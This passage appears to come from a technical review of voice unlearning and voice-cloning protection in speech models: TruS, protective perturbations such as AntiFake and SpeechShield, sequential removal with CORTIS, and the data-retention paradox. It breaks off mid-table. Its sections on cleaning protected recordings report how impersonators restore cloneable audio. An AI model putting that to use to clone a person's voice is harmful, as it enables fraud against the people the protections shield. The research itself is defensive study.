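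The number of speakers in the average voice had an erratic effect. Seen speakers scored 0.535 with an average of 10 people, 0.477 with 30 and 0.525 with 50. A larger group should give a steadier average, so the good result at 30 may be partly due to which people were included. Lee and colleagues seem to have chosen this setting using the same test speakers, which would make the main result for seen speakers look somewhat better than it should.

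### Is a weaker copy a removal?

Kim and colleagues' pass marks don't apply to these scores because Lee and colleagues used a different verifier, ECAPA-TDNN. Lee and colleagues also give no typical score for two strangers. The closest substitute is their test of sample-guided unlearning, which replaced the removed voices almost completely and scored 0.106 on the same verifier. If 0.657 indicates a good copy and 0.106 a different voice, TruS moved the score only about a third of the way from the first to the second.

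A score of 0.477 would also be well above the open-source toolkit's default threshold of 0.25, though that verifier may be scaled differently. On this evidence, TruS weakens the copy but does not remove the voice. No listening test was done, so people might hear a larger or smaller change than the verifier measured.

Teacher-guided unlearning did no better on F5-TTS, at 0.510, and TruS left retained speakers' voices unchanged. But TruS had this advantage because the researchers applied it only to removed speakers, whose identities they already knew. A real service would need a filter to recognise those speakers first, and the filter's errors would affect TruS. If the filter missed a removed speaker, the user would get a full-quality clone.

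If the filter recognises the speaker, the service could refuse the request or use another person's clip. The perfect filter on StyleTTS2 used another person's clip and produced a stranger's voice with no loss of clarity. Lee and colleagues object that this replaces one identity with another. TruS also makes false alarms less harmful, since a customer whom the filter mistakes for somebody else still gets usable speech in a voice somewhat like their own. For the person who asked for removal, however, a refusal is safer than a partial copy.

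### Hosted and downloadable models

All these measures depend on the provider controlling the computer that runs the model. ElevenLabs customers, for example, send the company a clip and get speech back, but they never receive the model. They can't export their voice clones either, so the company can disable one if the speaker complains.

Anyone can download the weights of F5-TTS and StyleTTS2, so a user can delete the code for a filter. TruS acts inside the network, but it is also added code, and the unmodified weights work without it. Lertpetchpun and colleagues chose to edit the weights for this reason.

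Companies that run downloadable models for paying customers could add their own lists and consent checks. Someone seeking protection would have to rely on each company separately, and the original developer has no technical way to make them cooperate.

Keeping the weights private would preserve the provider's control but would also prevent outside researchers from studying how to remove voices. Lee and colleagues could develop TruS only because F5-TTS was public.

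## Can people protect their own recordings from being cloned?

Redaction and blocking both need a developer's cooperation, but speakers can apply a protective perturbation themselves. This is a faint change that a speaker makes to a recording before publishing it, chosen so that a cloning model picks up the wrong voice. Because the change is part of the file, it could also work against someone running a downloaded model, whom no provider's filter can stop. Existing methods work well against the models they were designed for but are less reliable against others, and an impersonator can often remove enough of the change to clone the voice anyway.

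### How a faint change misleads a model

Training a model keeps the recordings fixed and adjusts the weights. Making a perturbation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the recording. Call the recording x, the change δ and the speaker encoder E. The protector looks for the δ that achieves

maximum distance(E(x + δ), E(x)), subject to audible difference(x + δ, x) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest change a listener should have to put up with. A program calculates how small changes to the recording would move its speaker embedding, makes the most effective ones, trims whatever exceeds the limit, and repeats.

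The goal is a clone that doesn't sound like the speaker, and changing the speaker embedding is a convenient substitute for optimising that directly. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) first defines the problem as lowering a speaker verifier's score for the finished clone, but describes direct optimisation of that score as inefficient and sometimes infeasible. It instead moves the embedding towards another real person's, because this gives better audio than moving it in whatever direction leads away from the speaker.

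Xu's method limits audible changes by using masking, in which a loud sound tends to hide quieter ones at nearby frequencies, as when a strong vowel covers a faint hiss. The program estimates how much change each part of the spectrogram can hide and cuts every change back to that level. At the strictest setting, it alters only the parts of the recording that listeners already can't hear. Earlier methods repeatedly rebalanced protection against sound quality, often over hundreds or thousands of rounds, and Xu's is up to 45 times faster.

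### Why protection may not transfer

AntiFake, which Zhiyuan Yu, Shixuan Zhai and Ning Zhang published in 2023, became the standard method that later researchers tried to outperform. It optimises the perturbation against several speaker encoders at once, because a change that misleads all of them may also mislead an unfamiliar one. It also asks people to help choose which other voice the clone should resemble.

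*De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested AntiFake on 25 speakers and six cloning models. The test included only clones that at least one of two speaker verifiers had accepted when the recordings were unprotected. The table gives the share that each verifier still accepted after AntiFake had treated the recordings.

| Cloning model | Known to the protector | Accepted by verifier A | Accepted by verifier B |
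|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | Yes | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| SV2TTS | Yes | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Tortoise | Yes | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| DiffVC | Yes | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| OpenVoice | No | 43.3% | 40.5% |
| SeedVC | No | 33.1% | 45.5% |

AntiFake almost eliminated successful clones on the four models it could be optimised for, but a third or more of clones still succeeded on the other two.

An inaudible perturbation can move an embedding a long way only by exploiting peculiarities of the encoder, and another encoder will have different ones. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this only on speaker verifiers in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*. For male voices, one perturbation raised the error rate of the verifier it was designed against from 1.2 to 56.7 percent, but raised a different verifier's error rate only to 18.0 percent. F5-TTS has no speaker encoder, so a perturbation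 designed for encoders would work on it only by chance.

A speaker can't know which model an impersonator will choose, and that model may not exist yet. Once somebody downloads a protected clip, the speaker can't update the protection on that copy.

Some newer methods try to depend less on any one encoder. *SafeSpeech* (2025) uses a complete speech model as a stand-in for the impersonator's and tries to make the recording useless for training it. *SafeSpeech* reports that the protection transfers to models with quite different designs. *Enkidu* (2025) and *CloneShield* (2025) look for universal perturbations, patterns that a speaker can reuse instead of computing a new one for every recording.

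*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on 18 open cloning models, including F5-TTS and StyleTTS2. It does not promote a protection method of its own, which makes its comparison more trustworthy than most. On most of the models, SafeSpeech and its variant SPEC damaged the clones most. Ordinary noise also disrupted two models, Spark-TTS and MOSS-TTSD, so a protection's success against them may owe little to its careful design.

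### Whether the protection survives cleaning

An impersonator who gets a poor clone may suspect that the recording contains a perturbation and try to remove it before cloning again. Fan and colleagues tested such removal against AntiFake and two other protections. The figures below are averages over the cloning models, with verifier A's result before verifier B's.

| Protection | Clones accepted, protected recordings | Clones accepted, after cleaning |
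|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15.2% / 16.4% | 66.0% / 76.2% |
| AttackVC | 10.8% / 10.8% | 75.0% / 86.1% |
| VoiceGuard | 3.6% / 3.9% | 72.3% / 83.0% |

Cleaning the recordings made most of the clones work again. In a listening test with 20 participants, clones made from cleaned recordings also sounded more like the real speaker than clones made from protected ones. The researchers then tested a perturbation designed with full knowledge of the cleaning method to withstand it. In that test, which used AttackVC and one cloning model, verifier B still accepted over 80 percent of the clones.

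*VocalBridge* (Abbasihafshejani, Sakib and Jadliwala, 2026) found a smaller effect over a wider range of protections. It measured the share of rejected clones that a verifier accepted after cleaning. Across six cloning tools and three verifiers, its method restored an average of 29 percent of rejected clones for SafeSpeech, 32 percent for AntiFake, 33 percent for GAN-ADV, 36 percent for POP and 45 percent for Attack-VC. Fan and colleagues' method did better against AntiFake, restoring 39 percent.

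These averages combine very different results from the three verifiers. For SafeSpeech and StyleTTS2, cleaning restored 56 percent of the rejected clones according to one verifier but 23 percent according to the most accurate one. The 27 listeners in this study rated only sound quality, so their ratings don't show whether the restored voices were recognisable. Still, even a 23 percent success rate leaves the speaker poorly protected, because an impersonator can make many clones and discard the bad ones.

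A version of the cleaner trained against only one protection also worked on the others, though usually somewhat less well. Therefore, an impersonator may not need to know which protection the speaker used.

Ordinary noise removal is much less of a threat to this protection, at least in Jin and colleagues' test. They applied it to recordings protected with SPEC, and most models still produced clearly worse clones than they did from clean recordings.

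### What the other side knows

Chen and colleagues studied how far someone could restore the original recording, depending on what that person knew about the perturbation. They tested speaker verifiers and made no clones. They measured the equal error rate, which is a verifier's error rate when it is set to wrongly accept strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the real speaker. A higher rate means the speaker is better hidden. The table gives the best result for male voices at each level of knowledge, using the verifier that the perturbations targeted. A network produces one of the perturbations in a single pass, and step-by-step optimisation produces the other.

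| Recording | Single-pass perturbation | Optimised perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Protected | 18.6% | 56.7% |
| Cleaned without knowledge of the perturbation | 3.9% | 13.0% |
| Cleaned with knowledge of the method | 1.2% | 30.7% |
| Cleaned by a remover trained together with the protector | 1.2% | Not applicable |

People who knew more about the single-pass perturbation were better at removing it, and the jointly trained remover restored the recording almost exactly. The optimised perturbation was harder to undo. People who knew nothing about it lowered the error rate more than those who knew the method, but they did so by damaging the recording, while those who knew the method brought it closer to the original.

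The near-perfect restoration is not a realistic attack, because a protector would have to train the remover and then let an impersonator have it. A speaker might want such a tool so that trusted people can recover the clean recording. A more realistic danger is that impersonators know the protection method, because they can download any protection that ordinary people can.

### The defenders' reply

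*SpeechShield* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier perturbations are easy to remove because they have little to do with the voice itself. Its method distorts the harmonics, the evenly spaced bands of energy that give a voice much of its character, and fills in the gaps between them. This makes the perturbation hard to remove without also removing speech.

In their main tests, the impersonator trains a model further on many protected recordings of one person, rather than using zero-shot cloning. The protection is meant to make the cloned speech hard to understand as well as unlike the speaker, so a high word error rate here means good protection. The table shows results for the BERT-VITS2 model, and the ranges cover five cleaning tools, including Fan and colleagues' method.

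| Protection | Word error rate | Similarity | Word error rate, after cleaning | Similarity, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 49% | 0.25 | 25–35% | 0.39–0.51 |
| SafeSpeech | 97% | 0.29 | 45–66% | 0.28–0.39 |
| SpeechShield | 95% | 0.11 | 71–93% | 0.11–0.27 |

Fan and colleagues' method weakened SpeechShield the most, but the resulting clones were still mostly unintelligible. MP3 compression, which might happen when someone uploads a recording, weakened the protection only slightly. Liu and colleagues designed the perturbation using BERT-VITS2, but it also worked fairly well against other models. Across five models, the average word error rate was 97 percent and the average similarity was 0.09. The protection was least effective against StyleTTS2, with a word error rate of 57 percent. Liu and colleagues did not test SpeechShield against VocalBridge.

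SpeechShield at first worked poorly against Seed-VC, a voice-conversion program that needs only one clip. The clones had a similarity of 0.79 because Seed-VC relies on a summary of the whole voice, called a speaker embedding, which SpeechShield had not targeted. Adding a term to the optimisation that pushed this embedding away from the original reduced similarity to 0.19, averaged over only ten trials. This suggests that even a method based on general features of speech needs some knowledge of the cloning model.

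The changes that make SpeechShield durable also make recordings sound worse. A program that predicts how natural speech sounds, with higher scores being better, gave SpeechShield 2.12 at the normal setting, compared with 3.23 for plain random noise. The gentlest setting scored 2.52 but allowed clones with a similarity of 0.24. A podcaster or voice actor might well refuse to publish recordings that sound like this. Xu's strictest setting should be much harder to hear, but a perturbation confined to inaudible parts of the recording may also be easier to remove.

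### Recordings that are already public

A perturbation protects only the copy of a recording that contains it. A single short clip is enough for cloning, so protecting most of a person's recordings does little good if another is online without protection.

The voice actor could protect a new demo reel, but clients use the reel to judge how she sounds, and anyone who saved the old one could still clone her voice from it. The celebrity would need every broadcaster and podcaster to protect their recordings before release, and years of interviews are already available. Somebody else posted the private woman's eight-second voicemail, so she had no chance to protect it first. If she still has the original, she can protect future copies, but not the one already online.

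Xu assumes that the impersonator cannot record the victim directly, and so do Fan and colleagues. But a fraudster who gets her to answer the phone can record her and doesn't need the voicemail. SpeechShield can run during a live stream or online meeting, and takes about two seconds to strongly protect a short clip. This might help her on a computer, but she would have to use it on every call and accept the loss of quality. It suits someone who is just starting to publish recordings and controls how they are released.

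### Watermarks and clone detectors

Watermarks, like protective perturbations, are hidden changes to audio, but they only help to identify the audio later and do not stop a model from copying the voice. Some watermarks survive cloning, so a speaker who adds one to a recording may be able to show that a clone came from it. A developer can also watermark everything its model produces.

Clone detectors detect traces that synthesis leaves in speech, so they work without a mark in the recording. They could help a bank or phone company reject a fake call, but only once the clone exists. Their accuracy depends on which model made the clone. Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on clones from each of their 18 models. The median equal error rate was under 1 percent for OZSpeech, 12 percent for F5-TTS and 41 percent for Qwen3-TTS. Guessing would give 50 percent.

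## Does removal hold for many people and for requests that arrive over time?

Most experiments on editing weights removed one to ten voices in a single training run. A company that offered removal to the public would get far more requests, and they would keep arriving as long as the model was in use. Methods that work in small tests have failed on longer lists of voices, and carrying out a later request can undo an earlier removal.

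### From one voice to a hundred

When Kim and colleagues used teacher-guided unlearning to remove one, three or ten speakers from VoiceBox, the number of speakers made little difference. Average similarity to the removed speakers stayed between 0.159 and 0.169, and similarity to the retained speakers stayed between 0.624 and 0.631. Sample-guided unlearning damaged retained voices more as the group grew, and their similarity fell from 0.586 with one speaker removed to 0.523 with ten.

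The comparison is not quite fair. The ten-speaker figures match those of the main experiment, which used 145,000 training steps, while the runs with fewer speakers used 10,000. Removing ten voices may therefore take more training than removing one.

A longer removal list also means more people who aren't on it but sound like someone who is. On Kim and colleagues' clips of such speakers, teacher guidance lowered similarity only from 0.637 to 0.622, while sample guidance lowered it to 0.411.

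Lertpetchpun and colleagues removed 1, 15 and 100 people from StyleTTS2, all of whom were in its training data. They used TGP and EGP, their two ways of retraining the voice module, with and without the triplet loss that pushes the module's output away from removed speakers. In the table, an AUC of 0.5 means that the model copies removed speakers just as well as retained ones.

| Model | AUC, 1 removed | AUC, 15 removed | AUC, 100 removed | Similarity with 100 removed, retained / removed |
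|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original StyleTTS2 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Perfect filter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.64 |
| TGP | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.79 / 0.78 |
| TGP with triplet loss | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.78 / 0.77 |
| EGP | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.83 / 0.81 |
| EGP with triplet loss | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.72 |

The best AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.77 and then to 0.64. With 100 people to remove, TGP made copies of everyone's voice slightly worse and gave the removed speakers almost no special protection. EGP with the triplet loss did better, but it raised the word error rate for retained speakers from 2.85 to 3.67 percent.

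People outside the training data were somewhat easier to remove in a group of 15 than people in it, with TGP reaching an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.66. The researchers had only 73 speakers from outside the training data, too few to test removing 100.

They blame the decline partly on crowding. Suppose a style is a single number, with Ben at 0, Cleo at 0.5 and Dan at 1. Ben and Dan have asked for removal, and Cleo's style is the target. With the researchers' margin of 0.3, the triplet loss for avoiding Ben reaches zero only when the output is at least 0.55, so training pushes it past Cleo and towards Dan. The loss for avoiding Dan reaches zero only when the output is at most 0.45, so no output satisfies both conditions. Real styles consist of many numbers, which leaves more room, but each additional person to avoid reduces that room.

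Crowding may not fully explain the decline, since the versions without the triplet loss also got worse. The researchers report 60,000 training steps and give no separate figure for longer lists. If every run was that long, each person on the 100-person list appeared in about a hundredth as many examples as a person removed alone. Longer training might reverse some of the decline.

### Does a removed voice turn into another one?

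A substitute voice carries a further risk when the list is long. Speech generated from Ben's clip might stop sounding like Ben and start sounding like Dan, who has also asked for removal. Lertpetchpun and colleagues measure this with Forget Set Similarity (FSSIM). Let F be the set of removed speakers, u a piece of speech generated from a clip of removed speaker i, φ(u) its speaker embedding, and ē_s the average embedding of speaker s. For each piece of speech they calculate

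average(u) = (1 / (|F| − 1)) Σ_{s≠i} similarity(φ(u), ē_s)

maximum(u) = max_{s≠i} similarity(φ(u), ē_s)

and then take the mean over all the generated speech. If one output scores 0.60, 0.65 and 0.91 against the three other people on a list, its average is 0.72 and its maximum is 0.91.

| Model | Average, 15 removed | Maximum, 15 removed | Average, 100 removed | Maximum, 100 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
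| Original StyleTTS2 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Perfect filter | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| TGP | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| EGP | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| EGP with triplet loss | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The averages are below 0.86, the verifier's threshold for calling two voices the same, but the maximums are above it. Lertpetchpun and colleagues conclude that the edited models still leak the identity of at least one removed person and call this an open problem.

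The perfect filter's scores cast doubt on that reading. The filter replaces every removed speaker's clip with a retained speaker's, so StyleTTS2 never receives a removed voice to copy. Yet its maximum scores are 0.91 and 0.94, the same as the untouched model's. Both are higher than 0.88, the score of the untouched model's copies against the clips they imitate.

FSSIM compares speech with an average of someone's recordings, which smooths out the differences between clips and probably raises the score. A longer list also offers more chances of a close match. A high maximum may therefore mostly reflect how much similarity this verifier finds between different people's voices. Some leakage could still be present, but no edited model scores more than 0.01 above the filter. The AUC is better evidence that removal fails for 100 people.

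Blocking also becomes harder with long lists. *MCE 2018* (Shon, Dehak and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest to recognise 3,631 people who had attempted fraud when phoning a call centre. The organisers found that errors increased as they lengthened the list. Only 40 percent of the entries beat the organisers' own system on the final test, which included thousands of unfamiliar callers. Speaker verifiers have since improved.

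### How a later request revives an earlier voice

In these experiments, the researchers had the complete list of voices to remove before training began. In their 2026 follow-up, Kim and colleagues instead removed voices from VoiceBox one after another, without reusing earlier speakers' recordings in training. Teacher guidance reduced the first speaker's similarity score from 0.721 to 0.164, but the score rose to 0.612 when the researchers removed a second speaker in the same way. Two real recordings of one person average 0.66 on this scale, so the first speaker's voice had almost fully returned.

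The table shows the first two speakers' scores across three requests. A voice counts as removed if it scores below 0.32, and retained voices should score at least 0.46.

| Method | First speaker, after requests 1, 2, 3 | Second speaker, after requests 2, 3 | Retained speakers, after requests 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-guided | 0.164, 0.612, 0.603 | 0.198, 0.546 | 0.624, 0.563, 0.582 |
| Sample-guided | 0.165, 0.178, 0.233 | 0.075, 0.101 | 0.479, 0.348, 0.315 |
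| Teacher-guided, smaller changes | 0.229, 0.344, 0.638 | 0.140, 0.555 | 0.565, 0.545, 0.580 |
| Teacher-guided, selected weights | 0.154, 0.482, 0.553 | 0.077, 0.434 | 0.592, 0.585, 0.548 |
| CORTIS | 0.162, 0.185, 0.172 | 0.122, 0.148 | 0.602, 0.553, 0.557 |

The training that preserves other people's voices also brings back the first speaker's. During the second removal, VoiceBox trains on clips of the second speaker, which it should respond to in a random voice, and on clips of retained speakers, whose voices it should continue. The retained speakers' clips reinforce the general rule of matching the voice in the surrounding audio, but the training includes no clips of the first speaker to reinforce the exception for that voice. VoiceBox can apply the general rule to people it has never trained on, so it imitates the first speaker again.

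Any further training on other people's speech could presumably have the same effect. A developer might accidentally restore removed voices while adding a language or improving pronunciation.

Sample guidance stopped the model from copying the first two voices, but only by ruining its ability to copy anyone. The two variants of teacher guidance adapt methods developed for image generators. One penalises large changes to the weights, and the other trains only the weights most relevant to the new request. Neither accounts for which changes had removed the earlier speakers, so with both variants the model could copy those speakers again.

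A related problem occurs in image generators, where forgotten images can return as the model is made to forget others. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, made a model forget 300 memorised photographs of faces one by one. With three of the five existing methods they tested, about half of the photographs the model had initially forgotten came back by the end, although the later training did not reuse them. Their own method, which also makes the model forget close variants of each photograph, reduced this to 3 percent. They targeted variants because photographs with easily recoverable ones were more likely to return.

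Damage to what the model should retain can also accumulate over successive removals. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed 100 celebrities one by one from an image generator. With five of the seven existing methods they tested, celebrities who should have stayed were recognisable in less than 1 percent of images, compared with 71 percent before the removals. With the researchers' own method, the figure was 66 percent.

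### How CORTIS protects earlier removals

Kim and colleagues' solution for VoiceBox, CORTIS (Cumulative ORThogonal Identity Suppression), uses teacher guidance but restricts which weights can change and in what direction.

The program first estimates how much each weight matters for removing the new speaker, i. It uses Fisher information, which for each weight is the average squared gradient of the training loss. Call this F_i. The program compares it with the weight's importance for retained speakers and for everyone removed earlier:

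saliency_i = (F_i + ε) / (max(F_retained, F_1, …, F_{i−1}) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A weight that scores 6 for the new removal, 2 for retained speakers and 3 for the first removal has a saliency of 6/3 = 2. Another weight that scores 8, 1 and 16 has a saliency of 8/16 = 0.5. The second weight matters more for the new removal, but the first removal depends on it heavily, so CORTIS is less likely to change it. CORTIS trains the 30 percent of weights with the highest saliency and freezes the rest.

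The trainable weights could still move in a way that undoes an earlier removal. During each removal, the program therefore saves the gradient at regular intervals and summarises these snapshots as a set of up to 40 directions. For later requests it merges the directions from all earlier removals into a matrix U of fixed size. After each training step changes the weights by δ, the program subtracts the part of the change that lies along those directions:

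δ ← δ − U Uᵀ δ

If a model had only two weights and an earlier removal used the direction (1, 0), a change of (3, 2) would become (0, 2). Training could still change the second weight, but it couldn't move the weights along the direction used for the earlier removal.

Weight selection and the projection both seem necessary. When the researchers selected weights but left out the projection, the first two speakers' scores rose back above the pass mark, to 0.334 and 0.397 after the third request. With both, every removed speaker's score stayed below 0.2 through five requests. After the fifth, the scores ranged from 0.033 to 0.178.

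This protection reduced retained speakers' similarity from 0.649 in the original model to 0.527 after five requests, a loss of about a fifth. Teacher guidance had removed ten people at once with a loss of under 3 percent. Kim and colleagues describe the scores over the five requests as nearly flat, but 0.527 is not far above the 0.46 mark, and five requests are too few to tell where the decline would stop. The scores also don't change steadily with the number of directions saved per person. After three requests, retained speakers scored 0.568 with 20 directions, 0.476 with 30 and 0.557 with 40, so chance may have a large effect.

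The five people also had clearly different voices, with no pair scoring above 0.233 for similarity. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if people with similar voices, such as two sisters, asked for removal a month apart. It tested only VoiceBox and used only automatic scores.

CORTIS is much faster than repeating teacher guidance. It took 3.5 hours on two A100 processors to handle the third request, compared with 29 hours for teacher guidance on the new speaker alone. Kim and colleagues estimate that teacher guidance would take 87.5 hours to remove all three people again, assuming 10,000 training steps per person. However, their earlier study removed three people together in 10,000 steps, so repeating the whole removal may take less time than they estimate, at least for a short list.

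### The retention paradox

Processing a new removal request can bring back voices that were removed earlier. The developer could prevent this by removing every earlier voice again with each new request, but it would have to keep those people's recordings, which the right to erasure may require it to delete. Kim and colleagues call this the data retention paradox.

Kim and colleagues present CORTIS as a solution because it needs no recordings of people removed earlier, but it does keep other records derived from those recordings.

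| Approach | What the developer keeps about people who asked for removal |
|---|---|
| Repeating teacher guidance for the whole list | About 15 minutes of training audio per person |
| Merging separately edited models | The original model, and an edited copy or recordings for each person |
| CORTIS | Fisher values for the weights and up to 40 gradient directions per person |
| Blocklist, including one that triggers TruS | One or more speaker embeddings per person |
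| Consent check | Nothing about people who never use the service |

Kim and colleagues reject merging partly because someone could use the edited copy to work out a person's removal direction, which depends on that person's data. But CORTIS calculates its Fisher values and gradient directions from the same kind of data and stores the directions openly. The directions for a handful of people could fill several gigabytes, while an eight-second voicemail takes up well under one megabyte.

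It is unknown whether anyone could recover a voice from these records. *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (Li, Zhang and Liu, 2023) reconstructed one-second clips from the gradients of a small model that recognises spoken commands, and a verifier matched 90.5 percent of the reconstructions to the original speaker. Each of those gradients came from a single clip, whereas CORTIS summarises gradients from many clips and uses a far larger model. Reconstruction should therefore be harder, but a developer can't assume that the records contain no personal data.

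The developer could at least keep a single running maximum instead of separate Fisher records, because the saliency formula uses only the largest earlier value for each weight. Wu and colleagues' image method goes further and calculates the directions to avoid from the sum of all past edits. A combined record is harder to connect to one person, except after the first request, when it describes only that person.

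Kim and colleagues object that merging requires the developer to keep the original model, which can still imitate everyone on the list. Teacher guidance normally uses a frozen copy of the original model as its teacher, so the objection would also apply to CORTIS if it used that copy for every request. The latest edited model could probably serve as the teacher instead, because the teacher generates its random voices from text alone.

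A blocklist avoids revival because adding a name changes neither the weights nor the other entries. Lee and colleagues propose such a list, a pool of opt-out embeddings, for TruS, their method of weakening a voice during generation. But the embeddings must stay on file for as long as the protection lasts, and a person can't change their voice if the list leaks. Systems like Jia and colleagues' speak in whatever voice an embedding describes, so a thief could use one to generate the listed voices directly if the list was made with the same encoder.

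The paradox matters less to someone who mainly wants protection. The woman with the eight-second voicemail might let the company keep an embedding for blocking. A voice actor who withdrew consent because she no longer trusts the company might refuse to let it keep anything.

Even checking that a removal has lasted requires a recording of the person. Kim and colleagues discovered that the first speaker's voice had returned because they still had clips to test with. A developer that had deleted all its recordings of the person could not run that test after the next removal request. The person could upload a clip and listen for their own voice, but would have to do so after every update.

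## Can a removed voice be recovered?

A removed voice can return by accident when the developer processes a later request. Someone could also try to restore it deliberately, by giving the edited model reference audio of a similar-sounding person or by training the model further on recordings of the removed speaker. Kim and colleagues tried versions of both methods on VoiceBox. Further training restored the removed voices when there was enough audio. Other evidence suggests that editing hides the model's ability to copy a voice without destroying it.

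### People who sound like the removed speaker

Kim and colleagues designed the first test to check that teacher guidance didn't make the model worse at copying retained speakers. It used retained speakers' clips that scored above 0.40 in similarity to at least one removed speaker's clip. The edit lowered the similarity between these speakers' voices and the model's copies only from 0.637 to 0.622, a slightly smaller drop than for retained speakers in general.

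They also measured the correlation, across all the retained speakers' clips, between how closely a clip resembled a removed speaker and how good the resulting copy was. If the model had been confusing sound-alikes with removed speakers, this correlation would have been strongly negative. It was slightly positive, at 0.14, so resemblance accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in quality.

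Kim and colleagues count it as a success when an edited model can still copy everyone else, because those people keep the use of their own voices. The benefit to the removed speaker is less clear. Some of those people sound like her, so faithful copies of their voices will too. The better an edit preserves similar voices, the closer the model can still come to hers. Widening the edit to cover those voices would prevent the people they belong to from using the model to copy them.

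This matters more the closer the sound-alikes are to the removed speaker. A score of 0.40 falls between the researchers' thresholds for a different voice (below 0.32) and the same voice (at least 0.46). These clips therefore resembled a removed speaker more than a typical stranger's would, but less than her own recordings usually do. A clip also needed to match only one clip from any of the ten people, so some matches may come from a single odd recording.

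The experiment did not measure how close the copies came to the removed speakers, because Kim and colleagues compared each copy with the bystander's own clip. A rough estimate is possible. Scale all the embeddings to length 1, and call the bystander's clip b, the removed speaker's clip f and the generated copy c. Then

c · f = (c · b)(b · f) + r

where r is any resemblance between c and f that does not come through b. If r is zero, a clip at the 0.40 cutoff gives a copy that scores about 0.622 × 0.40 = 0.25 against the removed speaker, which would pass as a different voice. To reach 0.32, the bystander's clip would have to score about 0.51 against hers, and some pairs of recordings of the same person score less than that. The true figure could be higher, since a copy may lose quirks of the bystander's recording that had set the two voices apart.

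An ordinary sound-alike is probably a poor substitute by the verifier's standard, but listeners may be easier to satisfy. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) describes a study of 798 regular viewers of a VTuber, a performer who appears online as an animated character. When they heard this performer's voice paired with someone else's, 56 percent judged the two to be the same person, although a verifier scored the pair at only about 0.18. The study used one performer and one trial of each kind, and both speakers were acting, so it is weak evidence about ordinary speech. Still, it suggests that a sound-alike could sometimes pass for the person despite a low score.

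### How common sound-alikes are

Kato's experiments used recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors. About 1,100 of them were on a list, and 65 freelancers were not. Kato used two programs to clone the freelancers' voices, then checked whether a verifier would wrongly match the clones to someone on the list.

| Outsiders' audio | Matched a listed actor, verifier trained on English speech | Matched a listed actor, verifier trained on Japanese voice actors |
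|---|---|---|
| Clones from Irodori-TTS | 46% | 18% |
| Clones from Seed-VC | 54% | 14% |
| Real recordings | 49% | 18% |

Real recordings matched about as often as clones, so the matches were mostly due to similarity between people's voices rather than a fault in the cloning. The length of the list also matters. On the English-trained verifier, an outsider's real clip matched an average of 3.9 listed actors, or roughly one in 280 of those listed. Finding a stand-in for one particular actor would therefore mean searching through a fair number of people, and a voice that passes the verifier might not convince a listener.

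A voice can match a listed actor without being copied from a real person. Kato also generated 60 voices from written descriptions, without reference audio, and 12 to 17 percent of them matched a listed actor, depending on the verifier. The two verifiers never flagged the same voice, so many of these matches may reflect quirks of one verifier.

Kato could not solve the problem by tightening the English-trained verifier's threshold. This reduced the share of Seed-VC clones attributed to the wrong actor from 19 percent to 0.3 percent, but it also reduced the share matched to their real target from 68 percent to 14 percent. An edited speech model doesn't apply such a threshold, but it still has to respond differently to the removed speaker and to the speakers who sound most like her. A voice actor's colleagues may sound unusually similar to her because they have similar training and perform in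 many styles.

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in language models, called the suppression-scope dilemma. An answer may depend partly on material the model should forget and partly on material it should keep. The paper's method estimates the contribution of the forgotten material and subtracts only that. The aim is to produce the answers the model would give if it had been trained only on the retained material.

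Meeting this standard would remove almost none of a model's ability to copy a person's voice. Kim and colleagues retrained VoiceBox without the ten speakers, and it could still copy them, so nearly all of that ability came from other people's recordings.

### Recordings the edit might not cover

The model could also mistake a recording of the removed speaker for somebody else's. One person's recordings vary a great deal. In the calibration by Kim and colleagues, pairs from the same speaker scored anywhere from 0.46 to 0.90. Sound-alikes start at 0.40, which leaves very little room between the removed speaker's clips, which the edit should catch, and bystanders' clips, which it should leave alone. A cold, a whisper or a bad phone line might be enough to make the edit miss the removed speaker.

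None of the experiments on edited weights tested altered recordings. The VoiceBox study drew each removed speaker's test clips at random from the same twenty minutes or so of audio as the training clips. A volunteer reading an audiobook probably uses one microphone in one room, so the model may have learned to respond partly to the recording conditions. If so, the edit would work less well on a clip from a party or a voicemail, and the test would not have revealed this.

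Lee and colleagues came closest to such a test when they used TruS with emotional speech. Their work doesn't settle the question, because they chose which clips to steer and the program never had to recognise anyone.

In an experiment that Kato cites, ten female voice actors read the same text in five character styles. A speaker verifier's equal error rate was 2.6 percent when it compared recordings in the same style and 25.1 percent when the styles differed. The experiment didn't test a speech model, but it suggests that an edit based on an actor's narration might not cover her character voices.

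The speaker could supply recordings in every style she performs and on several microphones. This would probably make the edit more reliable, but the edit would also cover a wider range of voices and come closer to those of her colleagues.

### Training a voice back into the model

In the second test, Kim and colleagues considered an attacker who has recordings of the removed speakers as well as the edited weights. They trained the model further on all ten speakers, once with about 15 minutes of audio per person and once with an average of one minute.

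| VoiceBox model | Similarity, removed speakers | Similarity, retained speakers | Word error rate, removed speakers | Word error rate, retained speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
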